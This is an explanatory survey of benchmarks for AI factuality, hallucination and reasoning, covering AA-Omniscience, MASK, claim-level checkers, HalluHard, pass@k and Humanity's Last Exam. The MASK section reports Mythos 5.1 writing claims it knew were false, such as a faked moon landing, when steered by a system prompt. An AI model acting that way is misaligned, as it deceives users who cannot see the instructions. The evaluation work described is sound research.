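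Model B may also be better if the system can search the web whenever the model abstains. If those searches always gave the correct answer, A would have 76 right and 24 wrong, and B would have 93 right and 7 wrong.

#### Results to late 2026

When Artificial Analysis introduced the test in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, which is what a model would get by never answering. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. The leader varied by field, with Claude 4.1 Opus best in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health.

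Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 in October 2026. The company removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. This version has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Net scores averaged two points lower than on the old version. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, 48.

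Claude Fable 5.2 has since taken first place on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The most accurate models still often guess when they do not know the answer. GPT-6.2 Astra was second to Fable 5.2 in accuracy, but at its highest reasoning effort (the setting for how much a model may think before it answers) it had a hallucination rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

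Fable 5.2's rate must be similar, because a net score of 67 with 79% correct means that about 12% of its answers were wrong, more than half of the 21% it did not get right. Claude Fable 5, released earlier in 2026, showed the same pattern. It had the highest net score and the highest accuracy but ranked 15th on avoiding wrong answers, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter.

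Knowing more can raise a model's hallucination rate, because the rate is the share of wrong answers among wrong answers and abstentions combined, and each additional correct answer shrinks that total. For example, a model with 90 correct answers, 8 wrong ones and 2 abstentions has a rate of 80%, though only 8% of its replies are false.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest rates on the leaderboard, both 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, first, at 1%. A model can achieve a low rate by abstaining on nearly every question, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy.

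A developer can reduce guessing without giving up correct answers. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% comes from the revised questions, so it is only weak evidence that that model guesses more than GPT-6 Astra.

#### Public and private questions

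Developers also run the public questions themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) gives Mythos 5.1 a net score of 0.57, or 57 on Artificial Analysis' scale. This was slightly below the score of the earlier Mythos 5, though within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often, so it gave both more correct and more incorrect answers.

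Fable 5.1 is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, but it scored only 43 on Artificial Analysis' full test. With about 600 public questions, chance accounts for no more than about 7 points either way, so it doesn't fully explain the gap. Some public questions may have entered the training data. Fable 5.1 also passes some requests to a less capable model, and the two organizations may have used different settings.

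Version 1.1 has a new public set. At launch, the public and private scores of 86 models differed by an average of 0.2 points. Repeating that comparison later would help show whether the public questions had leaked.

Jackson and colleagues note two other limits of the original test. All the questions are in English, and many of their sources come from English-speaking countries. And because GPT-5 wrote the questions, their wording may favor related OpenAI models.

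### Recall in other languages

A model may answer a question correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. ECLeKTic, a benchmark that Google researchers published in 2025, tests this with questions about facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages. The researchers translated each question into the other 11. If a model answers correctly only in the article's language, it has learned the fact but can't use it across languages. If it fails in that language too, it probably never learned the fact.

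*L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (Jain, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 3,471 questions about India in English and 19 Indian languages. The open model Gemma 4 31B answered 62.2% correctly in English, 66.9% in Hindi and 56.9% in Tamil. These differences may not be due to knowledge alone, because a language model translated the questions and the grader marked any reply in the wrong language as incorrect.

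The same project shows why people still need to check machine-written questions. One AI agent wrote the questions and another checked them, but three human reviewers then removed 20–25% of the questions that had passed. Both agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also got the highest score of the six models tested. Its lead may be partly due to its role in making the test.

### Questions with a false premise

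Some questions have no correct answer because they assume something untrue, such as "In what year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" She won two. FreshQA, a 2023 test of changing knowledge, includes questions like this, and a reply gets credit only if it points out the false assumption.

A test with only false premises would reward a model that objected to every question. Models sometimes reject true premises too. Haas and colleagues describe a model that was asked about Juan Guzmán, a Colombian footballer born in 1988. It replied that it could not find a player of that name and suggested he might not be a professional footballer. Evaluators therefore need to mix false premises with equally obscure true ones and count both kinds of error.

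### MASK, a test of honesty

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) tests honesty rather than accuracy. Evaluators record what the model states as true, then check whether it contradicts those statements under pressure from a user or a system prompt (instructions a developer gives the model before the conversation). The honesty rate is the share of prompts on which the model does not contradict itself.

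On 904 MASK prompts, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had a lower honesty rate than the other Claude models it had released since Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Mythos 5.1 was more likely than those models to write false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked, when a system prompt steered it to do so. In its written reasoning, it identified the claim as false but treated the request as low-harm. Such an answer could deceive a user who never sees the system prompt, though not a developer who asked for a hoax article.

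### Long answers and answers with search

Wei and colleagues left open whether accuracy on short questions carries over to long answers. A short question specifies which fact the model must supply, but a model asked for a biography also has to choose what to include. A model that does badly on obscure dates might write an accurate biography by leaving them out, and one that does well on them might still add false details.

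Search makes an even bigger difference. With search and other tools switched on, models got nearly perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified, so a closed-book score is a poor guide to how often a chatbot with search will get such facts wrong. These near-perfect scores may also overstate how well search works. SimpleQA's annotators had to supply a web page for every answer, so the test contains only facts already found online. Many real questions have no such page, or have several that disagree. A model can also misread the page it finds, as people do. In the check of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, six of the third annotator's answers contradicted the annotator's own source.

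Closed-book knowledge may still help a model search. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has to understand the context and acronyms in a request to search efficiently, and that a poorly calibrated model may search when it doesn't need to or fail to search when it should. They illustrate the first point with an example from a chat application. Their benchmark gives models no tools, so it can't measure how much a better closed-book score improves answers with search.

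## Checking long answers claim by claim

Evaluators learn little from marking a long answer right or wrong, so they usually break it into claims, each a single checkable statement, and look for evidence on each one. Software does most of the splitting and checking, and its mistakes affect the score.

### The five steps

Suppose a model writes this about an invented botanist:

> Ada Lindqvist was a Swedish botanist, born in Uppsala in 1871. She described 14 species of moss and won a medal in 1912. Her drawings are among the most beautiful in the field.

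An encyclopedia article confirms her nationality, profession, birthplace and the 14 mosses, but it gives 1873 as her birth year and mentions no medal. A typical checker handles the text in five steps, with a language model doing everything except the search itself:

| Step | Result for the biography | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Split the text into claims | Seven claims: Swedish, botanist, born in Uppsala, born in 1871, 14 mosses, medal in 1912, beautiful drawings | "Born in Uppsala in 1871" stays in one piece |
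| Make each claim understandable alone | "She won a medal" becomes "The botanist Ada Lindqvist won a medal" | The new wording leaves out "botanist" |
| Decide which claims evidence could settle | The remark about beauty drops out, leaving six | The opinion stays in, or a real claim drops out |
| Retrieve evidence | The search finds the encyclopedia article | The search finds a swimmer of the same name |
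| Label each claim | Four supported, two not supported | The botanist gets credit for the swimmer's medal |

If every step is done correctly, the score is four out of six (67%). Leaving the birthplace and birth year together as one claim lowers it to three out of five (60%), and keeping the opinion lowers it to four out of seven (57%). Accepting the swimmer's medal raises it to five out of six (83%).

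Splitting answers into claims is also unstable. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, ran one checker twice on the same answers, and the two runs produced the same list of claims for fewer than half of them. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, point out that when a sentence is split too finely, the fragments may lose context they need or change the sentence's meaning.

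A claim can be labeled "not supported" because the source contradicts it or because the source has no evidence for it. The encyclopedia contradicts the birth year, but it doesn't mention the medal, which Lindqvist may have won. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) counted the two kinds of claim separately for six models. For every model and every set of prompts, claims without evidence far outnumbered contradicted ones.

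Sources can also disagree with each other. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) uses a checker called FactReasoner, which assigns each retrieved passage a probability of being reliable, such as 0.99 for a trusted source. It then uses all the passages that support or contradict a claim to estimate the probability that the claim is true. A claim counts as true if this probability is above 0.5 and false if it is below.

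Several wrong claims may come from a single mistake. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes a model that got a historical figure's profession wrong and invented a life story to match. Its repeated attempts at the biography resembled one another, so comparing them would not have exposed the error. When asked only about the profession, the model gave inconsistent answers. Because errors within an answer can be linked, error bars should treat its claims as a group, as with reading-comprehension questions about the same passage.

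### FActScore, LongFact and SAFE

FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, was the first test to check long texts by splitting them into small claims. Its human-annotated set has 183 biography prompts, and the score is the share of claims that English Wikipedia supports.

LongFact followed in 2024 with 2,280 prompts on 38 topics. Its checker, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), uses Google Search instead of one encyclopedia. For each claim, a language model writes a search query, reads the results and writes another query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim.

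SAFE also discards claims that are irrelevant to the question. VeriScore, another checker from 2024, has no relevance check. Its developers objected that SAFE's check removed many claims that could have been checked against evidence, but leaving it out creates a different problem, described below.

How often do these checkers agree with people? Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, asked two graduate students to label more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The work took about ten hours, because the students had to understand the academic papers that the answers cited. The researchers then compared the students' agreed labels with those of SAFE and of a checker they had built themselves:

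| Comparison | Agreement on whether the cited source exists | Agreement on whether it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| HalluHard's checker with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |

SAFE checks claims against only the short snippets that a search engine returns. If the evidence is in a table or footnote deep in a document, SAFE may reject a true claim, and an ambiguous snippet may lead it to accept a false one. HalluHard's checker opens the full text. But with so few claims, its six-point lead over SAFE could be partly due to chance.

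Amatya and colleagues checked VeriScore in a similar way. Two of the researchers labeled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts, and both judged that 24 of these were not claims. VeriScore matched their agreed labels 84% of the time, while the two researchers agreed with each other 78% of the time. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of the claims VeriScore had accepted but only 65% of its rejections, so its scores are more likely to be too low than too high.

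LongFact has become too easy for strong models. Fan and colleagues cite OpenAI's figures, in which the GPT-5 family has a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact even without web browsing.

### Precision, recall and F1@K

The share of an answer's claims that have support is its precision. A model can get perfect precision by writing one safe sentence, so LongFact introduced a score that also takes account of how much the answer contains. If an answer makes T claims, of which S have support, then

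precision = S / T

recall up to K = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

K is the number of supported claims that earns full recall, and F1@K is zero if no claim has support. For K = 64, a long answer and a short one compare as follows:

| | Supported claims | Precision | Recall up to 64 | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 32 of 40 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
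| Short answer | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.27 |

The long answer scores much higher, although it contains eight unsupported claims and the short one has none. At K = 10, both have full recall, and the short answer scores 1.0 to the long answer's 0.89. The short answer stays ahead until K = 13, when the long answer overtakes it. Which answer is better depends on how much detail the reader wants, and whoever sets K decides that for every question in the test.

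The choice of K also determines how much the score rewards guessing. As long as an answer has fewer than K supported claims, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (T + K).

Adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported exceeds S / (T + K), which is half the current F1@K. That threshold is 32/104, or about 31%, for the long answer. For the short answer it is 10/74, so a model that has written ten supported claims would gain by adding one that is 14% likely to be supported. Once an answer has K supported claims, a new claim raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be supported than the existing claims are on average.

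Researchers often set K to the median number of claims in the answers of the models they are comparing. Jafari and colleagues object that this makes the target depend on those models rather than on what a question requires. Amatya and colleagues recalculated F1@K for one model's biographies, using values of K from different groups of models. The same biographies scored 0.44 at K = 5 and 0.33 at K = 29.

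### Important facts that an answer omits

Recall up to K counts supported claims but does not measure whether they are the ones a reader needs. If K is 64, a biography of Marie Curie that listed 64 true facts about her holidays would have full recall.

In an April 2026 paper, Jafari and colleagues compare the answer with a list of facts it should contain. Their software retrieves documents about the question, extracts facts from them and merges duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps answer the question) and for salience (how central it is to the topic). The software rescales both ratings from 0 to 1 and adds them to get the fact's importance. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all facts on the list.

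Suppose the list for Ada Lindqvist has three facts, and the answer covers the first two:

| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was a botanist | 5 | 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Yes |
| She described 14 mosses | 5 | 4 | 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 | Yes |
| Her brother was a priest | 2 | 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | No |

Plain recall is two out of three, or 67%. Weighted recall is 3.75 out of 4, or 94%, because the missing fact hardly matters.

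The researchers tested six models, most of them small, on biographies and on 200 prompts each from LongFact and LongForm. The models tended to cover the few most important facts better than the full list. Longer answers were not reliably better. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims for every fact on the list, and GPT-4o-mini made about five. Gemini's plain recall was slightly higher, at 44.4% compared with 42.6%, but its precision was ten points lower, at 28.6%.

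Jafari and colleagues conclude that current models do much better on precision than on recall. Their results support this for biographies and LongForm, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision. The gap also depends on the evidence, because precision falls when the retrieved documents omit true information. Jafari and colleagues, who relied mainly on Wikipedia, measured a precision of only 8% for Llama-3.1-8B on biographies. Amatya and colleagues tested the same model on a larger set of people and measured 14% with Wikipedia articles and 35% with web search.

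### Trivial, irrelevant and repeated claims

Some answers gain points from claims that are true but useless. In Amatya and colleagues' experiments, one model was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It replied that it might not have any information about him, then explained that garden designers consider the climate and the soil. VeriScore counted these claims as supported, and the reply earned 0.93 for factuality on a scale with a maximum slightly above 1.

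VeriScore also counted near-duplicates separately. In another biography, it counted "was a community leader" and "was an community leader" as two supported claims about the same woman. In a third, it counted bare song titles as supported claims.

The researchers measured the effect of irrelevant claims by having a language model identify them and no longer counting them as supported. For models that wrote long answers, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact, a set of general requests for factual information. The true effect is probably smaller, because the two people who labeled the sample of claims confirmed only 55% of those the language model had called irrelevant.

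### Testing the checkers

Developers of SAFE and VeriScore mainly used them to compare models, which leaves open how reliable the checkers are. FastFact-Bench, from 2025, helps answer that question. People extracted and judged the claims in its long answers, so researchers can compare a checker's results with human ones.

FastFact-Bench does not record which sentence each claim came from. Wang and colleagues, who introduced ElementCheck in August 2026, used GPT-5.1 to match the claims to their sentences. The 6,953 claims yielded 5,020 labeled sentences in 380 answers. Two people reviewed 500 of the matches. One agreed with GPT-5.1 on 97.4% of them and the other on 95.2%.

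ElementCheck keeps sentences whole where possible, to avoid the errors that splitting introduces. It first maps how each sentence connects the people, things and dates it mentions. If the map is compact and in one piece, a language model judges the entire sentence against the search results. If the map has long chains or separate parts, the model checks each connection. When the evidence settles some connections but not others, ElementCheck rewrites the unsettled parts as new claims and searches again. In tests with five underlying language models, it had the best average score among the checkers Wang and colleagues compared, at a moderate cost.

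However, sentence-level scores can't be compared with claim-level scores. In the Lindqvist biography, the first sentence fails because the birth year is wrong, and the second fails because the claim about the medal lacks evidence. The biography therefore scores 0% by sentence, but 67% by claim.

### Do methods for improving factuality work?

Developers also use these scores as training targets, and several research groups have reported that models trained this way make fewer errors. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent attempt to reproduce five such methods. The original papers used different models, training data, graders and metrics, so their results could not show which method was best.

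The researchers first rebuilt each method, following its original description as closely as they could. They could not fully reproduce the reported results of any method. For example, FLAME improved the factual precision of biographies, but the results did not support the claim that it did so without reducing helpfulness.

They then trained the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, with each of the five methods and scored the results with VeriScore. The table shows the results for 490 biographies, with K = 20. The last two columns leave out supported claims that were irrelevant:

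| Method | Claims per answer | Precision | Precision, relevant claims | F1@20, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

FAITH had the highest precision, but its biographies averaged three words, compared with 274 for the original model. It was trained on short answers to short questions, so it learned to answer everything briefly. The only other statistically significant gain was FactGRPO's improvement in F1@20 on relevant claims. That gain was small, and it was no longer significant when the researchers raised K from 20 to 23.

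A score can also rise because a model answers fewer questions. The developers of KnowRL had reported that it more than doubled accuracy on SimpleQA, and Amatya and colleagues found a similar increase when they tested the released model on 500 questions:

| | Before KnowRL | After KnowRL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions declined | 10.2% | 93.0% |
| Correct answers, of 500 | 9 | 2 |
| Reported accuracy | 2.00% | 5.71% |

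The accuracy figure leaves declined questions out of the denominator. After training, it was based on only 35 answers.

The five methods may still work at full scale. The researchers used one fairly small model, trained each version once, adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and gave FactGRPO about a tenth of its original training steps. The evidence about the scoring is stronger, because they graded the same answers in different ways. Switching from web search to Wikipedia changed the ranking of the methods that wrote long answers and lowered their precision by about 20 points, a larger change than the improvement from any training method.

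### True claims and supported claims

A claim can pass a grounded test and still be false, like the outdated holiday allowance copied from a company handbook, or fail the test and still be true. Suppose a company's annual report gives its revenue as $4.1 million, and the company later corrects the figure to $3.9 million. A summary of the report that gives the revenue as $3.9 million is right about the company but fails the test, because that figure isn't in the report.

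Whether to check claims against a source document or against the facts depends on the task. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a witness statement wants to know what the witness said, whether or not it was true. A patient who asks about a drug wants accurate information, and a faithful summary of an outdated leaflet could do harm.

Google DeepMind's FACTS tests measure several of these abilities separately. The grounding part tests whether a model keeps to a document it was given. Other parts test recall without outside sources, answers that use web search, and answers to questions about images. A model that does well on one part may not do well on another, since remembering a fact and reporting a document accurately are different skills.

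When Google released the combined tests, its own model scored highest. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an article written for newsrooms, urges skepticism when a company both designs a test and competes in it. It adds that Google used outside sources of data, kept some questions private and accepts models from other developers. It also notes that journalists work with messier material and under more time pressure than such tests reproduce.

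According to Fan and colleagues, scores on grounded tests can also mix invented claims with true ones that the model adds from memory. Adding a true claim breaks the instruction to use only the supplied document, but it is not invention. These tests also need a separate check that the answer is useful, because a model could avoid unsupported claims by copying one sentence from the document.

### HalluHard

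HalluHard asks for long answers and checks the sources that the tested model cites. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The tested model must cite a source for its factual claims, except in programming, where citations are rare.

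The checker extracts claims that have citations, then checks whether each source exists as cited and whether its text supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. Fan and colleagues give an example of the second kind of failure, a statement that SimpleQA includes "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation is correct, but SimpleQA excludes such questions.

For law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated claims divided by the number of claims the checker could verify. To limit costs, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each of these fields and checked up to five claims per reply. For programming, the rate is the share of replies containing at least one invented package, function or similar error.

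#### What web search changed

The researchers tested models released in 2025, two of them with and without web search. These are the hallucination rates:

| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| The same, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
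| The same, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

Search lowered the rate in most cases, and for Claude Opus 4.5 it more than halved the rates on research and medicine. The rates rose by two to three points for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and for Claude on programming, but this could be chance. Averaged over the four fields, the rate fell from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2. These averages are hard to interpret because they combine shares of claims with shares of whole replies.

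Search was much better at preventing invented sources than at preventing misreported ones. The researchers measured the two failures separately on the research questions:

| Model | Source does not exist as cited | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

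With search, GPT-5.2 usually cited a real paper, but about half of its claims went beyond what the paper supported. One likely reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. Claude's lower rate of unsupported claims may partly reflect its sources, since it cited more encyclopedias, which are easier to read, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers.

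A reader who clicks on a citation and finds a real paper could easily miss this kind of error. Someone has to read the relevant passage to catch it, which is what took the two students so long.

#### How to read the rates

A rate of 30% does not mean that 30% of the model's claims are false. The checker follows strict instructions. In legal answers, for example, it counts a correct statement as a hallucination if the citation has the wrong year, and it also counts a claim that the source only partly supports. But it ignores claims without citations, so leaving the riskiest statements uncited could lower a model's rate. It also does not count a claim as a hallucination if a technical problem keeps it from opening the source.

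HalluHard's questions were also chosen for their difficulty, and they are harder than most of what people ask. Half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Error rates in ordinary conversations therefore have to be measured separately.

#### Later turns and longer reasoning

Testing whole conversations exposes errors that single questions miss. In conversations about law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose in later turns. A model's earlier replies are part of its input, and in the research conversations, 3% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later, depending on the model. Rates fell in programming conversations, which tended to start with a broad request and narrow to a single function, so there was less for the model to make up.

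More reasoning did not always reduce errors. On legal cases without search, GPT-5.2's error rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% at low effort, rose to 33.5% at medium effort, then fell to 25.7% at high effort. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% throughout. At higher effort, both models made more claims and cited more sources, which gave them more opportunities for error.

The researchers also wrote 350 short questions to test when models abstain. Some asked about artworks and papers that do not exist, others about real but obscure ones. Models more often declined to answer questions about the invented items and more often made up answers about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data contain enough about an obscure paper to prompt a guess but too little to make it reliable. An evaluator who tested abstention only with invented names would therefore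 overestimate how reliably a model abstains when it lacks the information to answer.

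## Reasoning problems with checkable answers

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but confirming that 83 × 97 is right takes one multiplication. Evaluators can use problems like this to test reasoning on a large scale without judging prose.

### Four ways to check an answer

Multiple-choice tests are the easiest to score. But guessing among four options scores 25% on average, and a model can sometimes rule out options, or work backwards from them, without solving the problem.

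An exact-match test has no answer choices. The reply has to match a reference number, name or formula, and the grader has to recognize that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the web page for a test described below, says that a small OpenAI model extracts each final answer and compares it with the reference. It also says that another grader could judge edge cases differently, such as how much rounding to accept. In a data analysis test, Artificial Analysis uses both a model grader and a program that compares the numbers directly. The program can overrule the model grader only to pass an answer that the grader failed.

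For code, evaluators run unit tests, which feed the program chosen inputs and check what it returns. A correct program can pass however it is written, but some faulty programs also pass, as with LeetCode's judge. Strict time limits make some correct but slow programs fail. Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its grading of one scientific coding test to avoid counting such programs as failures.

Machine-checked proof is the strictest method. The model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and software confirms that every step follows from axioms or earlier results. A person still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. Such proofs now take much less effort to write. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the new models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

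### One model, several scores

A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets and how the evaluator combines them. Suppose a model answers five questions five times each (the numbers are invented):

| Question | Correct answer | The model's five answers | Number right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 7, 7, 7, 9, 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 40 | 40, 40, 38, 44, 50 | 2 |
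| 4 | 16 | 16, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 1 |
| 5 | 25 | 5, 5, 5, 24, 30 | 0 |

Single-attempt accuracy, or pass@1, is the average success rate of one attempt. Here, 11 of 25 attempts are right, so pass@1 is 44%. Majority voting scores the most common answer to each question, which is right for the first three of the five questions, so the score is 60%. Pass@5 counts a question as solved if at least one of five attempts is right. Four of the five questions are solved this way, so pass@5 is 80%.

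With more attempts than k, evaluators can estimate pass@k without running new groups of k. If c of n attempts at a question are right, the chance that a random group of k includes a right one is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For question 3, pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 70%. The score for a whole test is the average over its questions.

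A high pass@k score indicates a useful product only if there is a way to identify the correct attempt. A programmer can do this with good unit tests, but a patient who gets five different answers about a drug has no such check. Majority voting needs no answer key, so a developer can build it into a product. It removes errors that vary between attempts, as in question 3, but reinforces errors that the model repeats, as in question 4.

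Pass@k can't be calculated from pass@1 alone, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same questions. SRE-Bench asks models to work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. According to OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, it would have solved about 96% within four. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four, so it could solve nearly all the tasks, but not on every attempt.

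When nobody will recheck a model's answers, the relevant score may be pass^k, the share of questions the model answers correctly on all k attempts. In the invented example, pass^5 is 20%. Artificial Analysis uses pass^5 as the main score for its data analysis test, on the grounds that an analyst's answers should be reliable without rechecking.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied this stricter standard to 544 elementary prompts in groups of four close variants. One prompt, for example, asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently on repeated attempts and across a whole group. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The researchers kept only starting prompts that at least one of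 five models had got wrong, so these failure rates are higher than they would be for simple questions in general.

### GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. It is the most carefully selected part of GPQA, which Rein and colleagues published in 2023. Specialists wrote the questions. Other specialists in the same field then tried them, as did skilled people from other fields, who could search the web. The Diamond set keeps questions that the specialists answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. GPT-4 scored about 39% on GPQA in 2023.

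GPQA Diamond can no longer rank the leading models. OpenAI's announcement lists scores for six of them, from 92.6% for Claude Fable 5 to 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra. The gap is about seven questions, and chance alone could move each score by about 3 points either way. Each figure is also the model's best result at any reasoning effort, which favors lucky runs. Artificial Analysis removed the test from its main index in September 2026.

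### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research organization, and the data company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) because older tests had become too easy. Models already scored above 90% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the HLE paper published in *Nature*.

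Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. About 41% of the questions are about mathematics, 24% are multiple choice and 14% require reading an image.

A question reached human reviewers only if several leading models answered it incorrectly or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance. Of more than 70,000 submissions, 13,000 passed. After two rounds of review, the organizers removed questions in which the public had reported errors and questions that were easy to answer with a web search, which left 2,500.

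#### Errors in the answer key

Keeping only the questions that models get wrong also raises the share of questions whose reference answers are wrong. Suppose 5% of 1,000 submissions have a faulty answer, and models correctly answer 80% of the sound ones. The filter keeps only 190 of the 950 sound questions but nearly all 50 faulty ones, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. The faulty share rises from 5% to about 21%. Human reviewers then have to find those errors in subjects that few people know well.

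Audits suggest that Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains many errors. In 2025, the research organization FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the reference answers to HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. HLE's organizers partly reproduced the finding. Another group revised the test and compared eight leading models on the old and new versions. Scores rose by 7 to 10 points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions that had contained errors.

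The organizers responded with HLE-Rolling, which they update as people report problems. In September 2026, they released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis describes it as half reasoning and half knowledge. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 80.2% on it, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon 71.3%. The gap between the last two is well within the margin of error for a test of 1,000 questions.

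#### From 8% to 74%

When *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, the best score on the full original version was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

The progress is real, but the two figures were measured under different conditions. The early models had to answer from memory, while Fable 5.2 had tools. The early scores were also low by design, because contributors had thrown out questions that the models of the time could answer. The April 2025 cleanup of the test explains little of the rise, since Scale Labs found similar scores before and after it.

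Models have also become less overconfident on HLE. Scale Labs asks each model how sure it is of every answer. When the test first appeared, calibration errors were above 80% and accuracy was below 10%. The leading model on Scale Labs' current leaderboard has an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39%, so its stated confidence is still a poor guide to whether its answers are correct.

### Saturation

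A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score too close to the ceiling for the test to distinguish them. The ceiling can be well below 100% if the answer key contains errors. On such a test, a model whose score keeps rising may only be learning to reproduce those errors.

Benchmarks now saturate quickly. Dan Hendrycks, who helped create HLE, told Scale AI that the best model scored less than 10% on MATH, a set of competition problems, when he released it in 2021. Three years later, scores were above 90%.

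FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, was meant to last longer. It consists of original problems at or near research level, and in late 2024 the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. Tier 4, which Epoch AI added later, is harder still. These are OpenAI's figures from September 2026 for Tier 4 and two puzzle tests:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
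|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% | 73.2% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 95.0% | 92.5% | 90.0% | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |

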